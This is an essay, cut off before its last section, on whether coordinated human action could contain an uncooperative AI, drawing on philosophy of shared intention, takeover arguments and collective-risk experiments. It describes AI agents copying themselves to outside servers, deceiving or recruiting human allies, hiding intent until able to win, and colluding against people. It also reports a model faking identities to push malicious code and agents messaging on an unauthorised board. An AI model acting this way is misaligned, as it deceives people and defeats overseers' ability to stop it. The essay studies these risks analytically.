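# Whether coordinated human action can contain AI systems that lack shared intentions

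## The claim that people acting together could contain an uncooperative AI

The limited-threat claim is that people acting together could contain an artificial intelligence (AI) system that works against them, preventing it from causing a lasting catastrophe. Much of the wider debate over whether advanced AI endangers humanity concerns how capable AI systems will become, but defenders of this claim emphasize who can act together. People have governments, companies, armies and emergency services, and defenders hold that an AI system has nothing comparable.

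An uncooperative AI is a system that pursues an outcome its developers and other people do not want, and continues when they object. It need not be malicious or conscious. A trading program that keeps placing orders after its owners have tried to stop it would qualify. Containment means keeping a system's effects within limits people accept, by restricting, isolating, disabling or outmanoeuvring it.

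### The argument in four premises

No single author makes the whole argument. The version below joins claims from several writers, and some of them would reject the conclusion.

1. AI systems lack shared intentions. A shared intention is one that two or more agents hold together ("we are doing this"), with mutual awareness and readiness to adjust to one another.
2. Without shared intentions, AI systems cannot combine enough power to overcome organised human opposition.
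3. People will notice the danger, agree on a response and act in time.
4. Few people will misuse the AI or help it.

The conclusion is that people acting together could contain an uncooperative AI, which therefore could not cause a lasting catastrophe.

How much power is "enough" in this argument depends on how much opposition people actually mount. A system too weak to withstand a prompt and united response might still withstand a late or divided one. The claims about human behaviour therefore matter at least as much as the claims about machines, although the proponents spend far less time on them.

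Lacking shared intentions also doesn't imply lacking combined power. Agents coordinate when their actions fit together to produce a joint result, whether or not they share an intention. Drivers who keep to the same side of the road, for example, coordinate without planning anything together. To get from the first premise to the second, a proponent has to show that coordination on a dangerous scale requires shared intentions. Philosophers who study shared intention disagree about how much joint action depends on it.

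### Two readings of "lacks shared intentions"

The first premise can mean either that an AI shares no intentions with people or that AI systems share none with each other. Writers easily confuse the two meanings, and the difference matters a good deal for containment.

Suppose a company runs two AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. One manages the company's cloud accounts and the other handles its payments. Both start to act against instructions, and neither shares any intention with the staff. If the agents act independently of each other, the engineers can suspend them one at a time. But if the payments agent rents computers from an outside provider and the cloud agent copies both systems there, suspending them inside the company's network achieves very little. The agents share no intentions with the staff in either case,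 but the engineers' job is harder in the second because the agents work together.

So showing that AI systems cannot be genuine partners to people explains why containment might be necessary, but whether it would succeed depends much more on what the systems can do together. The two agents in the example need not have what a philosopher would call a shared intention. Two copies of one model, facing the same obstacle with the same objective, might take actions that fit together simply because they are copies.

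### Human power as a collective achievement

The case for the limited-threat claim often starts from a comparison with animals. People decide the future of chimpanzees, and the usual explanation is that people are more intelligent. A rival explanation is that people gained most of their power by building up technology and knowledge, which language allowed them to pool, and by coordinating with each other. Hunter-gatherers, who had done less of this, had little of the power that people have today, and other animals do hardly any of it. An AI system will arrive in a world where people already do it, so its advantage over them should be smaller, at least at first, than their advantage over chimpanzees. On this view, a single system slightly smarter than a person could no more take over the world than a lone human in the wild could take over a band of chimpanzees.

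Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), makes a similar point by comparing two imaginary people. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average person in present-day America, can get drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes almost entirely from other people's accumulated discoveries and the infrastructure through which they coordinate, rather than from his own intelligence. Grace applies this to the fear that one superhuman system would quickly invent decisive weapons. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant John von Neumann working on it. Grace argues that anyone who expects a somewhat superhuman machine to outdo such a project has confused one mind with a society, and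 she estimates that they are wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

She adds that a person's power depends on whether society lets them hold a job, own money, vote and be listened to. People could withhold all of that from AI systems.

The animal comparison looks even weaker when other species are considered. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on an internet forum, notes that chimpanzees share territory with lions and leopards, which are presumably less intelligent but kill them fairly often. There seems to be no general rule that the smarter animal dominates. The human case looks more like a single qualitative divide between people and other animals, and the post leaves open whether a second divide separates people from future AI. In the comments, one reader cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that chimpanzees beat people on some tests of working memory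 and reaction speed, and that learning from one another in large groups sets people apart. Henrich also describes isolated populations that lost complex technologies such as boats once their numbers fell below a critical size.

This is decent evidence against a takeover by one clever machine, but much weaker evidence against a takeover by many. If large, connected populations make a species powerful, then the thing to worry about is a large, connected population of AI systems, which an operator with enough hardware can produce by copying. Grace recognises this. Her best guess is that AI systems would easily do better than people both at extracting information from humanity's stockpile and at coordinating, which she says may leave them in a stronger position than the emphasis on individual intelligence suggests. She also thinks the outcome depends on quantity, with systems that together slightly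 exceed von Neumann probably unable to take over the world and systems equal to a million present-day civilisations probably able to. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but not an overwhelmingly likely outcome, which is some way short of the limited-threat claim.

### Dependence on people and their infrastructure

A separate argument concerns what an AI would physically need to escape human control. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, makes it in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper in the Journal of Cyber Policy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but the term usually refers to a machine that matches or surpasses general human intelligence. Mueller calls the idea an unscientific myth. His abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*, attributes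 the myth to three fallacies: that machine intelligence can become limitlessly general, that machines have goals and a desire to preserve themselves, and that superior calculation would bring unlimited physical power. The third, which he calls "omnipotence", is the one relevant to containment. Mueller argues that an AI would need physical capabilities such as robots, along with a power source and the infrastructure to maintain itself, and that a data centre cannot provide these without human help.

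He also thinks that people can correct a misbehaving system by reprogramming it. His example is a boat-racing video game in which an AI learned to circle the course because that scored more points than winning the race. Mueller blames a badly designed reward, and he is surely right. But this AI meets only half the definition of an uncooperative AI. It pursued a result its designers did not want, but it did nothing to stop them from changing the reward. A system is harder to reprogram if it interferes with the attempt or also runs on computers the programmers do not control.

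The argument that an AI would not be omnipotent is limited for a similar reason. Few catastrophes require unlimited power, and a system needs only enough to defeat the opposition it meets. People can exploit its dependence on electricity, but cutting the power can be disruptive because hospitals and banks may rely on the same data centres. If the harm falls on whoever acts first while everyone shares the benefit, people face a collective action problem, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each does better by leaving the burden to others.

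*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, uses AI's dependence on people to set out what human extinction would require. It argues that one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by altering its climate or ecological niche, and that AI currently does none of these. People supply AI systems with energy, raw materials and chips. Before a superintelligent AI could treat people as superfluous, machines would have to take over mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, the construction of data centres and the laying of internet cables. Each major step towards such an economy would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene, as would any move to give an AI autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction. Until then, the essay concludes, an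 AI intelligent enough to understand its dependence would presumably try to preserve humanity.

These requirements are useful because observers can check them, for example by seeing whether machines run a chip factory unaided. But they are requirements for extinction, and the limited-threat claim is broader: that no lasting catastrophe of any kind will occur. Richards and colleagues themselves accept that the misuse of quite ordinary AI could cause deaths on a massive scale. An AI that depended on human labour could also still be the one giving orders. If it needed power-station workers, it would have a reason to keep them alive and working, but they could still have lost control of the power station.

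The paper considers the possibility that an AI might manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. It recommends public education and software tools of the kind people already use against phishing. These measures reduce the number of people who fall for a deception, but not to zero, so the limited-threat claim needs some reason to think that the remaining helpers would be too few to matter.

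One of the essay's examples also weakens the argument it is meant to support. The essay cites the Late Devonian period to show that intelligence does not decide which species survive. During that period, the rapid spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is believed to have helped cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species. The plants had no intentions, shared or otherwise, but their separate effects added up. If that can happen, many AI systems could do great harm without combining forces in any sense that the second premise rules out.

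### The gorilla problem and a civilisation of AI systems

The best-known opposing argument is the "gorilla problem", which Edoardo Campanella of the Harvard Kennedy School explains in an essay that the Taipei Times published in 2024. About 10 million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise by chance to the lineage that led to humans. The two species still share almost 98 percent of their genes, but humans developed much larger brains and came to dominate the world, leaving gorillas at its margins. Campanella worries that people are about to do deliberately what the gorillas' ancestors did by accident. He draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* describes a threshold in human development beyond which no other primate could control or compete with people. Russell fears that AI could cross a similar threshold without anyone knowing where it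 lay, and that by then the system would have prepared for any attempt to switch it off.

A defender of the limited-threat claim can reply that the comparison with gorillas leaves out the ability on which the claim relies. Unlike gorillas, people can see the danger coming, talk about it and organise against it.

Critics reply that AI systems could also coordinate, and that a civilisation of them might do so far better than a human one. Its members could exchange information very quickly, pass on skills by copying them and, in principle, inspect each other's programs before deciding whether to trust them. If one medical AI advised every patient in a country, medical practice could change without a conference of doctors. One reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds that AI copies that share goals and update each other's memories would be much harder to destroy than any single body.

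AI systems would not have all of these advantages automatically. Inspecting another system's program builds trust only if the inspector can verify that this program, and no other, governs the system's behaviour. Developers do not normally train AI systems to share their internal states, and adding that ability would probably take substantial work. Coordination between systems endangers people only to the extent that the systems pursue ends people would oppose. Still, the critics' argument does not depend on every one of these advantages. If AI systems gain most of their strength from working as a group, the group could become dangerous while each member looks unremarkable when tested alone, which would make the danger harder to notice in time.

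### Degrees of containment

Whether people could contain an uncooperative AI depends heavily on how far it has spread. A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run it.

| Situation | What people would have to do | Who would have to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on its developer's own computers | End the process and revoke its access | One team |
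| A model that many customers use | Withdraw it and accept the loss of services that rely on it | The developer, its customers and perhaps a regulator |
| Agents with access to other organisations' computers | Trace the intrusion to its source (attribution), find each point of entry and close it | Several companies and public authorities |
| A system with copies in many countries | Find and delete the copies, or cut them off and limit what they can do | Governments, data-centre owners and private individuals, including rivals |

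Each successive row requires more technical work and agreement among more parties. A team that controls the only copy of an AI system can delete it without anyone's permission. If there are copies in many countries, a single government or hobbyist who keeps one can undo everyone else's work. Mueller's boat belongs in the top row, and success there is poor evidence that people would succeed in the bottom row.

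Containment does not always require deletion, however. Computer viruses can circulate for years after engineers have closed the weaknesses that made them dangerous. People might similarly contain a widely copied AI by denying it money, access and targets, even while some copies kept running. Success would depend on how quickly people closed openings compared with how quickly the AI found new ones.

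### Which evidence bears on which premise

Philosophical work on shared intention can clarify what AI systems lack according to the first premise, but not how much they could achieve without it. Researchers can test that by giving several systems a common task and observing whether their actions fit together, whatever one calls the internal states behind those actions. Later systems may succeed where the tested ones fail, and even a success would not show whether the group could prevail against people trying to stop it. Researchers can study that contest directly with mathematical models of cooperation and conflict, but the results depend on the payoffs they assume.

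The 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted without permission bear on two premises, since they show what the agents managed to do together and how long people took to notice. The record is biased because it includes only the incidents that somebody detected.

Laws, response plans and crisis exercises provide the most direct evidence about the premise that people will agree and act in time. An exercise can expose confusion over who has the authority to shut a system down. But its participants know it will soon end, and none of them has to live with the consequences of a real shutdown. Records of misuse are evidence about the premise that few people will help an uncooperative AI. They give only a minimum count, and the important number is how many helpers the AI would need, which might be very small.

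History offers many more cases, including dangerous people and technologies that societies took too lightly or too seriously. Unlike exercises, these cases involve real stakes and real delay. But historians remember failures better than threats that officials dealt with quietly, so a collection of misjudgements can show that people sometimes act too late, though not how often they do.

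## Shared intentions, and whether AI systems need them to act together

Philosophers disagree about what a shared intention is, and a machine could satisfy some of their accounts much more easily than others. The limited-threat claim needs an account on which AI systems cannot share intentions and are weak as a result. It is hard to meet both conditions, because an account that requires more of a mind makes it more likely that machines lack shared intentions but less obvious that a group would need them to do harm.

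### Three accounts of carrying a table

Suppose Maya and Tom carry a heavy table out to the garden. Maya walks backwards, Tom steers, and he slows down when she slows for the step. Philosophers want to know what Maya and Tom share that two strangers who happen to walk at the same pace do not.

Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, explains shared intention in terms of ordinary individual intentions. He treats an intention as a plan that a person has settled on. Unlike a desire, it has to be consistent with the person's other plans, and it puts pressure on them to find the means to carry it out. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, sets out seven conditions that together are enough for a shared intention. In the example of Maya and Tom, the first is that each intends that they carry the table. Their intentions also interlock, because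 each wants this to happen partly through the other's intention. They intend their subplans (the details that each fills in later) to mesh, so if Maya prefers the side door and Tom the back door, they have to settle on one. Each is willing to help if the other struggles, each would drop the plan if the other did, and each adjusts to the other as they go. Finally, all of this is common knowledge, which means that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on.

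The conditions rule out some cases that look like joint action. Bratman imagines two people who each intend that they go for a walk "in the mafia sense", by dragging the other along. Both intend the same joint activity, but their intentions don't interlock. In another of his cases, someone wants to travel to New York with a friend who means to drive, but plans to trick the friend into taking the train, so their subplans don't mesh.

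The philosopher John Searle thought that individual intentions could never add up to a shared one. On his account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, Maya has a "we-intention", a basic attitude of the form "we are carrying the table". Her intention to lift her own end derives from it. The we-intention is entirely in her head, so she could have it even if Tom were only stretching his arms or she were hallucinating him. For them to share an intention, Tom would need a matching we-intention, but Searle says little about how the two attitudes must be related.

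Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, begins with what Tom and Maya owe each other. In *Shared intention and personal intentions* (2009), she argues that people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". If Tom puts his end down halfway and wanders off, Maya is entitled to rebuke him, and he cannot cancel the commitment without her agreement. Bratman accepts that such obligations are common but thinks they are ordinary moral obligations that arise from promises and assurances. In his view, two people who sing a duet after telling each other "no obligations" still share an intention. Gilbert replies that the obligations are a special kind, separate from morality, and hold even when one party has coerced the other.

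### What children and apes suggest

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist at Duke University, has turned these ideas into a theory of what separates people from other animals. In *Shared Intentionality* (2025), he writes that partners in a joint activity both have the goal of acting together, and that this is common knowledge between them. They attend to the same things, but each has their own role and perspective. They tell each other what they need to know, and they may protest if a partner slacks off or takes an unfair share. Children develop this way of acting together first and later adopt the norms of a whole group. Tomasello proposes that humans are the only primates that developed it, because at some point in their evolution they came to depend on each other for survival.

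The evidence comes largely from comparisons between people and apes, and researchers dispute it. Some comparative studies suggest that chimpanzees and orangutans also make joint commitments, attend to things jointly and communicate cooperatively. Tomasello answers that if apes do all this, it is unclear why they have not produced anything like human culture. That is a reasonable question, but differences in language or group size might explain the absence just as well.

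Even if Tomasello is right, we can't infer from a fact about primates whether engineers can build AI systems that share intentions. He seems open to the possibility. *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (Tomasello, 2025) suggests that developers who want human-like AI could learn from the succession of increasingly complex kinds of agent that led to humans, who then formed shared agencies coordinated through language.

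### Which conditions an AI agent could meet

Bratman's account is the easiest for a machine to satisfy, because he identifies intentions by their function. He also allows that shared intention may be "multiply realizable", meaning that different arrangements could serve the same function. He was writing about people, but AI researchers took up his theory of planning long ago. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) recounts how it became the basis of the belief-desire-intention framework, a standard way of designing software agents.

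Suppose one AI agent writes a program and another tests it. The table shows what each of Bratman's conditions might require of them and how they could fail to meet it.

| Bratman's condition | What the two agents might do | How they might fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends the joint activity | Keep "release a working program" in their plans and reject steps that conflict with it | The goal disappears when the session ends |
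| The intentions interlock | Plan for the program to succeed through each other's work | Each treats the other as a tool that returns results |
| The subplans mesh | Revise their plans when these clash | They agree in writing, then ignore the agreement |
| Each is willing to help | Fix a fault that blocks the other | They help only when an instruction requires it |
| Each intention depends on the other | Stop if the other gives up | They carry on regardless |
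| Each responds to the other | Adjust to new messages and files | They work from outdated information |
| All of this is common knowledge | Read a log that shows what both have read | The log is available, but an agent fails to use it |

An engineer could check most of this by watching how the agents behave when something goes wrong. The answers would probably vary by system and task, so on this reading the claim that AI systems lack shared intentions is unlikely to be permanently true.

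Not everyone accepts this reading. *Acting with AI* (2026), which concerns legal liability for harm, applies Bratman's conditions to people who work with AI agents. It concludes that current systems form no we-intentions, hold no normative commitments and cannot take part in genuine common knowledge, so they create only a "functional illusion" of shared activity. That difference may well matter to a court deciding whom to blame, but an engineer trying to stop two agents has less reason to care about it, because agents that reliably work together are just as much of an obstacle whether their shared activity is real or illusory.

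If intention requires consciousness and AI systems are not conscious, then all seven conditions fail together. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes a distinction that the philosopher Velasquez drew in an argument about corporations. A person has intrinsic intentionality, because beliefs and purposes literally reside in a conscious mind, whereas a corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. Other philosophers propose different requirements. Christian List requires only that an agent represent how things are, encode how it would like them to be, and act on both, and he allows that electronic hardware could do this. Enactivists, who ground agency in the organisation of living things, require a system that maintains its own boundary and has norms that come from its own conditions of existence. Two of them, Barandiaran and Almendros,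 conclude that current language models are not agents.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) breaks agency down into capacities such as representation, planning, learning and autonomy, each of which a system can have to some degree, rather than setting a single threshold. Even a robot vacuum cleaner has several of these capacities to a low degree. The AI agents discussed in the paper have them to a much higher degree, though people still set most of the agents' final goals and leave the agents to work out the steps.

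If intention requires a conscious mind or a living body, AI systems therefore probably lack shared intentions. But they might not need them to act together. On Velasquez's account, a company has only as-if intentions, but it can still buy a rival or ruin a town because its decision-making procedures combine the work of many people. A group of AI agents might not even need people inside it to act this way.

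### The argument that machines can have no will

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, go further and argue that no machine will ever have a will. They wrote *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), and in the university's publicity for it, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), they say that every AI application rests on human intentions, even when people intend it to produce random outputs. This is true in a sense, but it offers little reassurance, because a trading program that people intended to build can still place orders that none of them intended.

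Landgrebe and Smith (2023) also make a more ambitious argument in *Why machines do not understand*. They reason that a computer can reproduce only what mathematics can model, and that mathematics cannot model a will or consciousness. They divide the world into "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, and complex systems, such as living organisms. A complex system keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no stable set of possible states. Equations describe it only partially, as a forecast describes the weather. They conclude that no computer can match human intelligence, because it is the product of a complex system.

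In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith restate the argument in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking across all the cases at once:

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

Here $X(t)$ is the quantity at time $t$, and $E[X]$ is its average across all cases. The counterexample comes from Ole Peters's work on economics. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth across all players grows by 5 percent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins as often as she loses loses about 5 percent of her wealth a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After 100 rounds, average wealth is more than 130 times the original stake, while the typical player has about half a percent of her stake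 left.

Machine learning depends on a similar kind of regularity. Developers choose the model that makes the fewest errors on a sample of data, but theory guarantees comparable results on new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the sample. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing cases from outside any such distribution, so good results in training don't guarantee good results later. They conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible.

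That conclusion doesn't follow, because a system can succeed without a guarantee that it will. People also learn from a limited past and then face new situations, with no theorem guaranteeing that they will cope. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain responds adequately to such situations without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence, but they don't show that only a brain could have it.

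An anonymous reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten raises further objections in *Your Book Review* (2023). Whether a computer can reproduce general intelligence is an open question. According to a principle of the physicist David Deutsch, for example, a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require the equations and initial state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. This is a good reply to a plan to copy a brain particle by particle, but AI developers are not trying to do that. The reviewer notes that the brain handles more than intelligence, and that it is unclear how many of its processes a machine would need. The program AlphaZero, which Chai and Railton discuss, reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself, without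 copying how any person plays. AlphaZero doesn't refute Landgrebe and Smith, who accept that machines can surpass people in confined settings with fixed rules, but it does show that a machine can match a human ability by other means.

The reviewer also cites the progress of language models, which Landgrebe and Smith say test scores exaggerate. They point to an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from a software engineering test, which found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them and signs that the models' training data included some of the solutions. They concede, however, that a flawed test cannot prove that an ability is absent. Their own assessment has also shifted. In 2022 Smith said that the convincing outputs of the text generator GPT-3 had come to look like "clever parlor tricks". By 2026 he and Landgrebe described language models as very effective in software engineering, provided that people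 review the output carefully.

The most important objection for containment comes from the reviewer, who suggests that complexity might prevent AI safety rather than AI. If no model can predict how a complex system will behave, engineers cannot offer formal guarantees about an intelligent machine, let alone thousands of them in a changing economy.

Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right and no machine ever has a will, a machine could still be difficult to contain. Fourie reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, in a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, created several fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code.

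### How agents can coordinate without sharing an intention

Searle gave two examples of coordination without shared intentions. In one, people scattered around a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. They are responding separately to a common signal, whereas a dance troupe could make the same movements as a joint performance. In the other, business school graduates who have read Adam Smith each pursue their own profit, believing that this will benefit humanity. They don't act together in Searle's sense, but a market can still coordinate them. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and builders use less of it and mines dig more without anyone having planned this.

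Social insects coordinate with even less understanding. An ant that finds food leaves a scent trail on the way home, other ants follow and strengthen it, and the colony gets a supply route that no ant planned. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that theories of group agency cover collectives "from ant colonies to corporate boards". Similarly, an AI agent could save a working password in a shared folder, where the next agent to open the folder can use it, without either needing any idea of a common project.

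Coordination can even be one-sided. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes cooperative intentions, which require the active cooperation of everyone involved, from coordinate intentions, which a single agent can carry out by using its knowledge of what others intend. A burglar who times a break-in to the guard's rounds coordinates with the guard in this sense. An AI system could similarly plan around the predictable behaviour of other systems or people without their consent.

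Copies of one model can also coordinate by running the same policy, the rule that determines how likely the model is to take each action in a given situation. Copies in the same situation have the same probabilities, so they will often choose alike. Suppose two copies must pick the same one of eleven servers without communicating. If the policy gives one server a 90 percent probability and each of the other ten 1 percent, the copies match with probability 0.9² + 10 × 0.01² ≈ 0.81. Two agents that were equally likely to pick any server would match only one time in eleven.

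Choosing alike isn't always useful. Two copies of a model carrying a table must take opposite ends, but they might both go to the same one. They need something to tell them apart, such as numbers and a rule that odd numbers go left, or different roles from their developer. Similarity also gives people an advantage, because engineers who have the model can rehearse against it as often as they like, and a trap that catches one copy will probably catch many others.

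The best defence of the premise that AI systems cannot combine enough power without shared intentions is that coordination without them may be fragile. Bratman describes a stranger walking down Fifth Avenue beside two friends. All three keep a similar pace and avoid collisions, and each knows what the others are doing, but the stranger is not disposed to help if one of the friends stumbles. He might even be looking for a chance to get in their way. AI systems that coordinate only in this way could stop coordinating once people started to interfere.

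Some could, but markets and ant colonies often recover from disruption. Buyers find new suppliers when a factory burns down, and ants lay a new trail when something blocks the old one. A group also does not always need to be resilient to cause serious harm, as the Late Devonian plants suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar human case, in which polluters' separate projects together cause severe environmental damage. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as joint action.

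### How many copies there could be

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat all of humanity combined, simply because there could be so many of them. Developers need far more computing power to train a system than to run one copy of it. Using Ajeya Cotra's estimates of both amounts, Karnofsky imagined that around 2036 a company would train a system able to do anything a remote worker can do. The computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be over 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and about 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware.

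Karnofsky considers the objection that people could switch off the servers. He thinks the AI systems could get around this by using payment, threats or deception to recruit human allies who would rent property and computers for them, or by staying on a company's own machines while appearing to do their normal work. He expects they would mostly behave well until they had a realistic chance of winning, much as people planning a revolution avoid isolated, doomed attacks.

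Some of Karnofsky's assumptions have dated. He regarded a start around 2036 as fairly early, but it no longer looks especially early. He also pictured a single system that would be as capable as a remote worker before anyone copied it in large numbers. Instead, several companies sell competing models, and businesses already use them as agents even though the models still do many tasks worse than people. Chai and Railton cite a survey of 1,000 developers of business AI in which 99 percent were exploring or building agents. Many newer models also do lengthy reasoning each time they run, so running a copy may cost much more than Karnofsky supposed.

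If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power as he estimated, the same computers would still run several million copies, more than the number of people in the US armed forces.

Karnofsky stipulates that the AI systems coordinate against people and asks what would happen next, so he assumes what a defender of the limited-threat claim denies. He thinks it reasonably likely that systems trained in similar ways would share goals, or would find it easier to coordinate with each other than with people, but he says there is no clear answer.

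### Whether rival AI systems would check each other

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that AI systems would naturally form a coalition against people. Coups are already a danger in human societies, and competition between powerful parties helps keep them in check. He sees no special reason to expect AI systems to escape such checks. He also objects to comparing people's future with the fate of horses, which lost out to humans because they coordinated so badly. People are building AI systems and bringing them into human society, where each begins by serving a particular person, whereas horses never did this with humans.

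Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts that 20 superintelligent systems with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity. He argues that people could not join the arrangement because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. Suppose two such systems want the same data centres. A fight would damage the data centres, so both systems may do better by dividing them. If each can verify that the other will keep the bargain, and people can neither verify nor enforce a bargain, the systems have little reason to reserve a share for the human owners.

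A bargain like this requires very little goodwill. Each system could be waiting for a chance to cheat, like the stranger on Fifth Avenue. One critic of Hanson points to the European colonial powers, which fought each other constantly and still divided Africa, Asia and South America among themselves, often at the expense of their local allies. The comparison isn't exact, because African and Asian societies had not built the European armies and could not cut off their supplies in Europe.

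Hanson and Yudkowsky may partly be describing different periods. While AI systems depend on owners who pay for their hardware and can replace them, people have something to offer in any bargain and can punish those who break one. As people contribute less to production and defence, they become less useful as allies, and Yudkowsky's prediction becomes more plausible. Hanson's checks could also fail earlier if competing companies rely on agents that run the same model, because those agents may behave almost identically even though the companies are rivals.

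No definition of intention can settle how often agents from different developers would keep a bargain, or what a group of copies would do after engineers shut down a third of it. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. Whether they shared an intention depends on which account of shared intention one prefers, but whether the messages made them harder to stop doesn't depend on that choice.

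## Models of cooperation and conflict, with laboratory tests

If AI systems can act together without sharing intentions, people might still stop them by acting together too. But people can fail to do this even when they all want the same result. Suppose ten companies discover that a rogue AI is renting computers from each of them. The AI will be too weak to do harm if at least eight cut it off, but each company can do so only by closing a profitable service for a week. Every company would prefer to be one of the two that stay open. If three or more stay open for that reason, the AI can still do harm, although all ten would rather have closed than let that happen.

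### Tasks for one, for many and for everyone

The difficulty of this problem depends on how individual efforts combine. Some tasks, which economists call "best-shot" tasks, need only one good effort. For example, if one security team finds the flaw that an AI uses to break into computers, the team can publish a repair for everyone to use. If twenty teams work independently and each has a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). Teams may still leave the work to each other, but a company that would lose more from an attack than it would spend on the search has a good reason to search alone.

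In a threshold task, like the one the ten companies face, total effort has to reach a certain level, and an effort that falls short may achieve nothing. No single contribution is indispensable, so each participant is tempted to hold back.

A "weakest-link" task fails if any one party fails. Keeping a model's weights secret is an example, because a single leak exposes them. The chance that someone leaks or defects grows with the number of people involved.

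| Containment measure | Type of task | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down an agent that runs only on its developer's computers | Best shot | The developer can do it alone |
| Find a repair for a flaw that an AI exploits | Best shot | Everyone can copy the repair |
| Install the repair | Threshold | The AI runs short of targets once most owners have installed it |
| Deny a spreading AI computing power and money | Threshold | It cannot operate on a large scale if enough providers refuse it |
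| Delete every copy of a model | Weakest link | One surviving copy can produce more |
| Ban the training of more powerful systems | Weakest link | One developer that carries on can build one |

Containment does not always require deleting every copy, so people have some choice about which type of task they face. A defender of the limited-threat claim should therefore prefer plans that still work if a few people defect.

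### A game with a shared target

Researchers have studied threshold tasks in the laboratory, mostly to learn about climate change. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put players in groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, every player anonymously paid €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If the account reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had left, and the researchers spent the €120 on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the players had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance, depending on the group, of losing everything they had left.

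A player who pays the fair share of €20 has €20 left. If nobody pays, each player has €40 but may lose it, so the expected amount left depends on the risk.

| Risk of loss | Remainder if everyone pays €20 | Expected remainder if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 percent | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 percent | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At 10 percent, players who cared only about money did better by paying nothing, so the failures there are not evidence that people cooperate badly. At 50 percent, paying and not paying are worth the same on average, though a cautious player would prefer the certain €20. Only the 90 percent version tests whether people cooperate when doing so is clearly more profitable, and half the groups failed in that version.

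Most of those failures were narrow, which is the worst outcome for the players because they have given up the most money without reaching the target. A player who pays €18 in a group that ends with €116 can expect to keep only €2.20, compared with €4 if nobody had paid. At a 90 percent risk, even a selfish player should be willing to pay up to €36 if the payment was certain to bring the group to its target, because €4 for certain is worth as much as a 10 percent chance of €40. But players could not be certain of this, because they did not know what the others would do.

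The players knew the risk, but governments would have to estimate it. A government that mistook a 90 percent risk for a 10 percent one would hold back for reasons that seemed sensible.

Later versions of the game changed the rewards and the players' wealth. In a follow-up that the Max Planck Society describes in *People don't put a high value on climate protection*, success in one version paid for planting oak trees, which would mainly benefit later generations. None of the eleven groups reached the target, compared with seven of ten and four of ten in two versions with other rewards. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) reports that players who started with between €20 and €60 shared the effort unfairly. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) reports that poorer players contributed disproportionately. If this carries over to AI, the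 companies and countries with the most computers might leave much of the burden of containment to others, even though they control most of what an AI would need.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt about their prospects, though this did not change the behavior of committed free riders. Cooperative players can make up for a few free riders in a threshold task, but not in a weakest-link task.

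### When nobody knows how much is enough

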